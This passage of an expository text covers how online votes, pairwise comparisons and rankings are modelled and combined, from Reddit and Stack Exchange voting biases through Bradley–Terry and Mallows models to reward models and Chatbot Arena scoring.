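The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, with a margin of error of about five points, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When one image came from the top 5% of its community and the other from the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Within the top quarter, differences in score revealed very little about which image the majority preferred.

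These results are less favorable than those from 2015, and Glenski and colleagues call the two only partially consistent. They point out that without a separate measure of preference, it is unclear how well a model has to fit before its estimates count as evidence about what people like. The game also has weaknesses. Many players came from a Reddit community about online games and may have had different tastes from the original voters, and few pairs had very different scores. Players also often disagreed with each other, so many pairs had no strong majority preference for the scores to match.

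### Why the order of votes matters

The methods so far treat three upvotes and three downvotes the same way regardless of the order in which they were cast. The Chinese Voting Process, which Lee, Jin and Mimno proposed in 2016, also uses that order. It is named after the Chinese Restaurant Process, a standard model in which newcomers tend to choose the tables where most people already sit.

The model has two stages. A user first picks an answer to vote on, or writes a new one. The chance of picking an answer at rank $k$ is proportional to $1/(1+k)^{\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ means that votes are more concentrated at the top. The user then votes positively with probability

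$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(q + \lambda r + \mu s + \nu u), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $r$ and $s$ are the shares of positive and negative votes so far, and $u$ is the answer's length compared with its rivals. If users tend to agree with the majority, a vote against the majority is more surprising, and it changes the estimate of $q$ more.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that each receive three upvotes and three downvotes. The table shows the estimated quality as the votes come in.

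| After vote | Three up, then three down | Up and down in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | −0.363 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.237 | −0.230 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 6 | −0.175 | −0.166 |

The fourth vote on the first answer goes against all the earlier votes and cuts the estimate by more than half. After six votes, the first answer rates only 0.009 lower than the second, so the order of the votes makes little difference in this example. Both estimates end below zero partly because the researchers leave out the first vote, which was an upvote in each case.

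The model was fitted to 82 Stack Exchange forums and to 363 of the products from the Amazon study. Its estimates of quality matched the tone of users' written comments more closely than the displayed order did. The model also predicted which answer would get the next vote better than the restaurant process did, but this advantage disappeared after about 50 votes, by which point an answer's rank and its number of votes were closely linked.

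Amazon's customers were the most likely to vote on reviews near the top and the most willing to disagree with the majority. This fits the corrective voting that Sipos and colleagues reported, but it isn't independent confirmation because both findings come from the same data.

### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

In the Chinese Voting Process, position affects which answer a user votes on but not whether the vote is positive. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) add that missing effect in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. They ask how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared at a different rank with a different record of earlier votes.

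The method starts by reconstructing the rank and the record of each answer at the time of every vote. It then fits the model

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right),$$

where $R$ is the share of positive votes so far, $L$ is the relative length and $D$ is the rank, with 1 at the top. Each answer has its own $q$, each question has its own $\nu$, and the whole community shares $\lambda$ and $\beta$. A penalty on large values keeps the estimates from running off to infinity when an answer has only upvotes.

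Finally, the method averages the predicted chance of an upvote over many combinations of rank and earlier votes, weighted by how common they are in the community:

$$\hat{Q} = \sum_t E_{R,D}\left[\sigma\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the successive votes, so $\hat{Q}$ is the number of upvotes the answer could expect under typical conditions.

Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and length doesn't matter. Answer A has quality 0 and answer B has quality 0.5. The table gives their chances of an upvote in two situations.

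| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list, 90% positive so far | 80% | 87% |
| Fourth in the list, 50% positive so far | 67% | 77% |
| Average of the two | 74% | 82% |

If A has always been in the first situation and B always in the second, the raw votes favour A by 80% to 77%, but averaging each answer over the same situations favours B by 82% to 74%. This correction depends mainly on the fitting, which must correctly estimate B's quality as higher. The averaging then preserves that order.

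Liu and colleagues say that votes at low ranks should count for more because they are harder to get. In one of their examples, two answers each receive three upvotes, one always at rank 1 and the other always at rank 2. The estimates are 0.466 for the first answer and 0.486 for the second. With three downvotes each, they are −0.467 and −0.486, so both upvotes and downvotes count for more at the lower rank.

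The second result, however, depends on a toy dataset that contains only downvotes, which makes the fitted $\beta$ negative. In a real community where a high rank attracts upvotes, $\beta$ is positive. A downvote on the top answer is then more surprising than one on a low-ranked answer, and the downvote at the low rank counts for less. If voters behaved like Amazon's customers and favoured answers ranked too low, $\beta$ would tend to be negative. The sign of $\beta$ is therefore a rough test of whether position bias or correction is stronger. On Stack Exchange's politics site, the predicted chance of an upvote falls further down the ranking, so position bias seems to be stronger there.

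### The results on Stack Exchange

Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 120 largest communities on Stack Exchange, using data up to October 2022. They kept questions with at least five answers besides the one the asker had accepted. Since nobody knows the true quality of the answers, they used two substitute measures, the tone of the comments on an answer and a rating of its helpfulness. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o produced both measures.

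By either measure, the new ranking did better than both the raw vote totals and the Chinese Voting Process in about three quarters of the communities, though the improvement was modest. The next table shows Kendall's rank correlations for the politics site, including a test on simulated votes for which the researchers knew the true quality.

| Ranking | Simulated votes | Tone of comments | GPT-4o's helpfulness rating |
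|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes minus downvotes | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Chinese Voting Process | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Counterfactual Voting Adjustment | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.26 means that the method and GPT-4o put about 63% of pairs of answers in the same order. Raw votes match GPT-4o's order for 54% of pairs, which is close to guessing. The older model, the Chinese Voting Process, had already made most of the improvement over raw votes. Even on votes that Liu and colleagues simulated from their own model, the new method's gain over the older one was tiny. The significance tests in their summary of the results compare the new method with raw votes, not with the older model.

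The votes may also be better than the low correlations suggest, and the substitutes for quality may be poor. GPT-4o rated the tone of the comments and the helpfulness of the answer in a single reply, with instructions to consider the comments, so the two measures aren't independent. Comments often don't judge the answer. In the researchers' sample prompt, the answer recommends books on an area of mathematics, and two of the four comments just link to more lecture notes. Commenters, like voters, can see the score, which weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that comments reflect independent opinions because they take more effort than votes. The study also didn't compare GPT-4o's ratings with those of human experts.

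### What the adjustment assumes

To treat the averages as answers to "what if" questions, Liu and colleagues assume that only relative length affects both an answer's context (its rank and earlier votes) and the next vote. But other things clearly could, such as the author's fame, which may attract early upvotes and also impress later readers. The model has no term for reputation, so its estimate of an answer's quality would include some of the effect of fame. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that terms for reputation, images or code could be added.

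They also assume that the quality a reader perceives affects only that reader's vote, but a good answer earned its earlier upvotes partly by being good. Giving each answer its own $q$ helps, but when an answer has only a handful of votes, it is hard to tell steady quality from a lucky start. Some combinations of votes and position are also rare. For example, an answer with mostly downvotes seldom appears first, so a prediction for that case relies heavily on the formula.

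The data don't include people who read an answer and don't vote. If misranked items attract more votes on Stack Exchange, as they do on Amazon, the decision to vote contains information the model can't use. Liu and colleagues note that the framework could use records of what people read if a site made them available.

### Changing what voters see

A website can also reduce these biases before people vote. Dev and colleagues suggest hiding the score and the author's reputation until a reader has voted, or delaying the vote. Hiding the score would stop people from following it, but they would still vote mostly on items near the top and could still vote to correct the order.

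Changing the order of posts addresses that part of the problem. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg in which a random order produced the least biased ratings but risked boring users with dull posts. Shuffling only part of the list carries less of that risk. In the image game, differences in score among the top quarter of posts meant little, so a site could shuffle those posts without making the list noticeably worse. Glenski and colleagues therefore recommend partial randomization to weaken the influence of earlier votes. It wouldn't help posts that never get near the top unless the site also reserved a few visible places for new ones.

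## Combining many people's choices into one ranking

Even if a website removed every bias from its votes, the voters would still disagree. To show everyone the same list, the site needs a consensus ranking, a single ordering computed from many people's choices. The best way to compute one depends on why people disagree.

### Mistaken judges and different tastes

Suppose 60 of 100 teachers prefer essay A to essay B. If one essay really is better, some of the teachers are wrong, and the aim is to work out which ones. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

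Suppose 60 out of 100 diners prefer fish to lamb. Nobody is mistaken, and asking another ten thousand diners would only estimate that share more precisely. A cook who can make just one dish needs a fair compromise, which may depend on how much each group dislikes the other dish.

The numbers are the same in both cases, but the two cases need different methods. A teacher who constantly disagrees with the others is probably careless, so it makes sense to give that teacher's opinions less weight. Giving less weight to diners who disagree with the majority would erase the minority's tastes. Search clicks contain both kinds of disagreement, since some people click carelessly and others who search for "Michael Jordan" are looking for a different person with that name.

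### The most likely true order

The Mallows model describes judges who are all trying to report the same true order, $\sigma^*$. The chance that a judge reports the ranking $\sigma$ falls with $d(\sigma,\sigma^*)$, the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order:

$$P(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) = \frac{e^{-\eta\, d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the judge's accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the true order is A, B, C and $\eta$ is 1, the model gives these chances:

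| Reported ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 49% |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 1 | 18% each |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 2 | 7% each |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2% |

A judge with an $\eta$ of 2 reports the true order 76% of the time, while one with an $\eta$ of 0 ranks at random.

Each pair that a judge puts in the wrong order multiplies the probability of that judge's ranking by the same factor. If all judges are equally accurate, the most likely true order is therefore the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements in total with their rankings, known as the Kemeny ranking. The economist Peyton Young argued in 1988 that Condorcet's reasoning leads to this rule.

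Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, and 42 items have about $10^{51}$. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, approximate the Kemeny ranking with a greedy method. For each item, they count how often judges ranked it above the other items and subtract how often judges ranked it below them. They place the item with the highest total first, then repeat the count with the remaining items to fill the next position. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) also uses a greedy approximation.

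The Mallows model ranks essays but doesn't estimate how far apart they are. It also treats swapping two nearly equal essays as no less serious than swapping two very different ones.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model does provide distances. Write $\pi_i = e^{u_i}$ for the strength of item $i$, so that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the likelihood of all the results is

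$$L = \prod_{i,j} \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\right)^{w_{ij}} .$$

Maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make $L$ as large as possible. Setting the derivative of $\ln L$ to zero gives one equation for each item:

$$W_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} .$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of comparisons item $i$ won, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times people compared $i$ with $j$. The right side is the number of wins the model expects. In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo solved these equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying

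$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)} .$$

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into a different update:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i\,\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}} ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance, under the current strengths, that $i$ beats $j$. The less likely a win or a loss was, the more it counts.

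This example uses 45 comparisons among three pages, A, B and C, with 15 for each pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. Both methods start with all strengths at 1 and update A, then B, then C. The table shows the strengths of A and B as multiples of C's.

| Round | Zermelo: A, B | Newman: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42, 1.82 | 3.58, 2.18 |
| 2 | 3.27, 2.06 | 4.06, 1.98 |
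| 3 | 3.65, 2.07 | 3.99, 2.00 |
| Solution | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

The utilities, which are the logarithms of the strengths, are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so B is halfway between the other two. Newman's update reached the same answers as Zermelo's more than a hundred times faster on some datasets. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that Newman's update is more efficient.

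A solution doesn't always exist. If A wins every comparison, raising its estimated strength always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, showed that a unique solution exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In other words, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

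When the data fail this test, Newman adds a prior, which is an assumption about the strengths made before seeing the results. The prior has the same effect as giving every item one win and one loss against an imaginary average opponent. With this prior, if A beats B ten times out of ten, the estimated chance that A wins the next comparison is about 94% instead of 100%.

### Whole rankings and random walks

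Maximum likelihood also works for Plackett–Luce, which treats each ranking as a series of choices. As with Bradley–Terry, the likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find the best utilities by repeatedly adjusting them to raise the likelihood.

Many engineers instead split rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry, which can go wrong if they keep only some of the pairs. Suppose people rank pages A, B and C according to Plackett–Luce, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so that A is above C in 80% of rankings. If an engineer keeps only neighbouring pairs, A beats C just 73% of the time. The figure is lower because it leaves out the rankings with B between A and C, and A is usually on top in those. Collecting more rankings would not correct the error, but it would make the engineer more confident in the wrong figure.

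Keeping every pair avoids this error, but a ranking of ten items comes from nine choices and produces 45 pairs, so software that treats the pairs as independent will understate the margin of error. Someone who ranks ten items also counts 45 times as much as someone who compares two, which is hard to justify if the aim is a fair compromise.

*Rank Centrality* (2012) scores items using a random walk instead of maximising a likelihood. A walker stands on one item, picks another at random, and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the other item won. The walker moves to better items more often, and the share of time it spends on each item is that item's score. With the 45 comparisons above, the walker spends 4/7 of the time on A, 2/7 on B and 1/7 on C.

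These shares exactly match the strengths because the traffic between any two items is equal in both directions. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that the time spent on $i$ multiplied by the chance of moving to $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, which stays the same if we swap $i$ and $j$. The number of random comparisons the method needs for $n$ items grows only slightly faster than $n\log n$. With fewer than about $n\log n$ comparisons, some items may have no link to the rest, so no method could rank them all.

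### A game for labelling images

In *Learning Consensus Opinion*, Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009) collected comparisons through Picture This, a Microsoft web game. Two strangers saw the same query and images, and each picked the image that best matched the query. If they agreed, both earned points that they could exchange for prizes. Each game began with three images. The number rose after each agreement and fell after each disagreement, staying between two and nine.

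Each player saw the images in a different random order, so position couldn't favour any image across the whole dataset, and two cheats who always picked the first image would do no better than chance. Players could also choose "no good image", which counted as a vote for an imaginary neutral image. This gave the utilities a zero point, as the "click nothing" option does in a click model.

In 34 days, players made about 5.2 million choices on 427 queries. Each choice implies that the chosen image is better than every other image in the round, which gives about 18 million pairs. Human partners agreed about half the time, compared with the 28% expected by chance.

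The researchers permanently assigned each player to one of two servers, then used the data from one server to predict choices on the other. They compared three models. The first scored each image by the share of rounds it won, and the second was Bradley–Terry. The third, which other researchers had designed to predict moves in the board game Go, kept a bell curve of plausible utilities for each image and updated it after every choice.

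Bradley–Terry and the Go model made about a third as many errors as the ranking from Microsoft's own image search. Win rates did nearly as well with all the data but fell further behind when data were scarce. A win rate ignores the strength of the opponents, and about two thirds of rounds showed images of similar quality by design, so an excellent image often competed with other excellent ones.

All three models improved when the training data also included choices on which partners had disagreed, so an engineer who discarded those choices as noise would lose useful information. But the test counted only choices on which partners agreed, which probably made prediction easier and left out the images that divide opinion.

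Bennett and his co-authors also compared the Bradley–Terry rankings with editors' ratings for 60 queries. The rankings and ratings put 67% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers consider this in line with the quality of editorial judgments. When the rankings and ratings disagreed, the researchers often thought the players were right, though they call this an anecdotal impression.

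The points system also affected what the choices meant. Players earned points for matching a stranger, so the best strategy was to pick the image most people would pick. A player who would want a car when searching for "jaguar" might still choose the cat. Such choices are useful for estimating a consensus but hide minority tastes.

### Students who grade each other

Raman and Joachims studied a case closer to Condorcet's, in which the judges also differed in reliability. Students in a university class of about 170 did group projects, then graded other groups' posters and reports. Each of the 42 posters received about 24 reviews, and each of the 44 reports about 13.

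Students may mean different things by the same score. On average, they gave the posters 8.2 out of 10, while the teaching assistants gave them 7.5. Asking graders to rank the posters instead avoids this problem, because a generous grader and a strict one can still put them in the same order.

To estimate reliability, Raman and Joachims gave each grader $g$ a separate accuracy $\eta_g$ in the Mallows model. Their algorithm first estimates the true order as if all graders were equally accurate. It then raises $\eta_g$ for graders whose rankings are close to that order, lowers it for the others, and estimates the order again with the new values. They extended Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce in the same way, multiplying the utility gaps by $\eta_g$.

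Without these weights, most methods ordered 20% to 30% of pairs differently from the staff's final grades. Methods that used only the order of each student's scores did about as well as those that used the scores themselves. Averaging the scores also worked surprisingly well.

An error of 20% to 30% is close to that of a single teaching assistant. A ranking based on one assistant's grade per project disagreed with the final grades on 22% of pairs, even though the staff had used the assistants' grades to set the final ones. The assistants disagreed with each other on 34% of pairs for reports and on 48% for posters, and the poster figure is almost as bad as random. These figures are very uncertain because each project had only about two assistants' grades.

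Next, the researchers added ten imaginary lazy graders who scored at random. The Mallows methods ranked all ten among the 20 least reliable graders for posters, and seven or eight of them for reports, where each student had reviewed fewer projects. Even 100 lazy graders usually did little harm to the estimated grades.

This shows that the method can detect random grading, but $\eta_g$ measures agreement with the consensus. A student who recognises an unconventional but excellent project would get a low reliability score. If that score counts towards the student's own grade, as Raman and Joachims suggest, students have a reason to guess what others will think, much like the players of Picture This.

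The study also didn't test whether ranking is easier than scoring. The students gave scores on a ten-point scale, and the researchers worked out the rankings from those scores.

### A majority winner that comes second

When people's tastes differ, reasonable methods of combining their rankings can produce different winners. Suppose 55% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 55% to 45%, so A wins under majority rule.

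The Borda count instead scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. A scores 55%, B scores 72.5% (the average of 45% against A and 100% against C), and C scores 22.5%. The winner is therefore B, which everyone ranks first or second, rather than A, which 45% of people rank last.

Bradley–Terry also puts B first if every pair has the same number of comparisons. The fitted utilities are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

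| Pair | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting utilities make each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. With equal numbers of comparisons, an option's expected wins rise with its utility, so the fit ranks the options by wins, as the Borda count does.

The result depends on which pairs people compare. If they compared A with B ten times as often as any other pair, the same fit would put A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, so an analyst who believed in a single true order would still have to choose between two models that give different winners.

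Which winner serves people better depends on how much A's supporters value B, which the rankings leave out. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. A's average utility is then 0.55. If A's supporters value B at $x$, B's average is $0.45 + 0.55x$, so B is the better choice whenever $x$ is more than about 0.18.

### Hidden differences among raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but that the model isn't given, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. When a Bradley–Terry model is trained on data with hidden context, and all pairs are equally common, its utilities rank the options in the same order as the Borda count.

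This order matches the order of average utility if the hidden differences act like ordinary noise that is independent and equally spread for every option. The two orders can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. In one example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly pleases the majority and badly harms the students who need them.

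More data of the same kind can't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone. They also point out that the Borda count rewards dishonesty. In the earlier example, A's supporters could claim to rank the options A, C, B. B's score would then drop to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 55%.

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. The method was tested on comparisons of chatbot answers, half rated for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. One version of the model explained 63% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined.

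The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, this version rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the bottom of the range lets a small group of raters veto an answer, which makes sense for dangerous instructions but much less for matters of taste.

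Another approach is to model the groups directly. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, a share $\omega_h$ of people belongs to group $h$, and each group has its own utilities:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_h \omega_h\, \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i^{(h)}-u_j^{(h)})}} .$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of groups with different preferences as notoriously difficult to analyse. One problem is that different populations can produce the same comparisons. If half of people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. The obvious compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, but we can't tell which population we have from one comparison per person.

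Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish the two populations. In the first population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, anyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. A company that wants to find such groups therefore needs to record which choices came from the same person.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority preferences among options can form a cycle, as they can among ranking functions. If a third of people rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each option loses to another by two to one. Bradley–Terry can't represent this cycle and gives all three options the same utility. Fang and colleagues point out that, for $n$ options, the model describes $n(n-1)/2$ win rates with only $n-1$ free numbers. With ten options, it has nine numbers to describe 45 win rates.

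The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has some flaw of this kind. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
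- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority rule breaks the first condition when there is a cycle. The Borda count breaks the third. In the 55–45 example, it puts B above A, but without C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 55% to 45%.

One response is to accept an incomplete ranking. *Selective Preference Aggregation*, by Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, orders two items only if a large enough share of people agree on which is better. In the 55–45 example, a threshold of 80% would leave A unranked against both rivals. This shows where people disagree, but a search engine still has to put some page first.

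### How much a single ranking can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility people can lose when a system learns only from comparisons. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility of what the system chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people can end up with as little as half the average utility that was possible.

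Their model gives each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that people choose between $i$ and $j$ with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on $\beta(u_i-u_j)$, where a larger $\beta$ means less noise. Some noise helps because it reveals how strongly people feel. In the 55–45 example, if everyone values their second choice at 0.9 and $\beta$ is 5, A's supporters often pick B by chance, so A's share against B falls from 55% to 35%. The comparisons then favour B, which also has the higher average utility.

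But choices reveal strength of feeling only up to a point, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. Suppose 20% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. With a $\beta$ of 5, the minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. Every pair of options then splits about 50–50, so a system that gets one comparison per person can't distinguish A from the others. A's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08, but if there are many options, the system will almost certainly choose one of the others.

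Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} ,$$

which is 2.53 when $\beta$ is 5. The Borda count, and therefore a standard Bradley–Terry fit, has a worse guarantee. Its distortion is at most the square of this number, 6.4, and for large $\beta$ it can be about twice the minimum. The same concern applies to public leaderboards that rank language models with a Bradley–Terry fit.

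A rule called maximal lotteries, which picks an option at random from the same kind of mixture as the von Neumann winner, achieves the minimum. The short proof starts from the fact that the best option can't beat the mixture more than half of the time. Two straight lines, one above the logistic curve and one below it, then turn that win rate into a limit on the difference in average utility.

In practice, developers also require a trained language model to stay close to the original model. With this restriction, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while a training method based on maximal lotteries keeps the same guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much utility is lost with typical users.

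A system that knows something about its users can give different groups different mixtures. If half of people want only A and half want only B, no single mixture can give them an average utility above 0.5, but giving each group what it wants raises the average to 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap.

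They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the best single mixture would have given people 8% more utility than the new method did, and 28% more than the method based on maximal lotteries did. However, the original limit still applies if group membership is unrelated to what people like.

### A ranking for each person

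A shop that can show every customer a different list may not need a consensus ranking. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) estimated individual preferences from 311,089 wine purchases by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online shop. They sorted the wines into categories by region, grape and price, and assumed that a customer who had bought from one category but never from another preferred the first.

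Most customers buy too little to reveal a complete ranking, so the model combines information from similar wines and similar customers. The utility of category $j$ to customer $i$ is

$$u_{ij} = x_j^{\top}\beta_i + \alpha_j + \lambda_i^{\top} f_j + \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

The first term is the customer's taste for known features such as region and price, and the second is the category's general popularity. The third captures buying patterns that the known features don't explain. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ follows the Gumbel distribution, so the outcome of each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model.

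In tests on purchases from categories new to the customer, the model's top recommendation was correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for recommending the most popular category the customer hadn't yet bought from. With ten recommendations, the model found 9.1% of the new categories customers went on to buy from, compared with 7.6% for recommending by popularity. Versions of the model that used only the known features or only the hidden patterns did worse than recommending by popularity.

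A customer who has never bought a Burgundy may never have seen one. Chen, Fuh and Tsai therefore weight each pair by one over the estimated chance that the customer considered both categories, much as search engines weight clicks by viewing rates. They assume this chance is the product of two probabilities, one for each category.

This correction is weaker than the one for clicks, because the shop's data don't show what customers looked at. The researchers estimate the chance from how often each pair appears in their data, and a pair appears only when a customer bought from exactly one of the two categories. A category that sells well because people like it therefore looks like one that many people saw, and its pairs get less weight in either case. The published comparison also doesn't include the model without the weights, so it is unclear whether the weights improved the recommendations.

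## Users' reactions to language models as preference signals

A chatbot usually gives one answer instead of a list of results, so its users have no second result to skip. They still react to the answer, and each kind of reaction involves a different comparison.

| Reaction | What the user compared the answer with |
|---|---|
| Voting between two answers side by side | The other answer |
| Pressing thumbs up, thumbs down or a heart | Nothing on the screen, only what they expected |
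| Copying the text | Nothing on the screen, perhaps the effort of writing it themselves |
| Editing the text | Their own improved version |
| Sending a follow-up message | What they had asked for |
| Reading for longer, or moving the mouse over the text | The other answer if there are two, otherwise nothing |

Only the vote and the edit give a clear relative judgment. The other signals are harder to interpret. For example, a programmer might copy code to use it, or to ask another chatbot why it doesn't work.

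### Training a reward model on choices

Nobody could judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgments. They first collect pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$ and ask a person to choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for each answer $y$. If the person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

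$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}} .$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss, and the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence.

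The language model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and developers train it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones without a separate reward model.

This loss requires two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to only one. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up. The classifier treats answers without a thumbs-up as negative examples, although many of the users who received them were satisfied and didn't press anything.

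### How Chatbot Arena scores models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that collects votes on pairs of language model answers. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site calculates its scores with a logistic regression. Each vote is a row with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression finds the Bradley–Terry scores that best predict the winners. Arena then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

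The leading models are very close by this measure. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the ranking for 16–22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501. A gap of 26 points means the first model should beat the tenth about 54% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

Some of a model's score may come from its style. To measure this, Li and his co-authors added the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length, to the regression. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02). They also added the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

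Length had the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of August 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. But this correction may remove some real quality, because an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be more useful, and the regression can't separate length from usefulness. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

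Position bias occurs here too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into votes between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

A single score per model predicts votes less accurately when two models are closely related. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 1.8 million votes. Between versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. Like the red and blue buses, closely related models share most of their qualities, so voters decide on the few details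 that differ. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one.

### Rising standards

The "both are bad" button collects an absolute judgment alongside the relative one, so researchers can compare how stable the two are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed.

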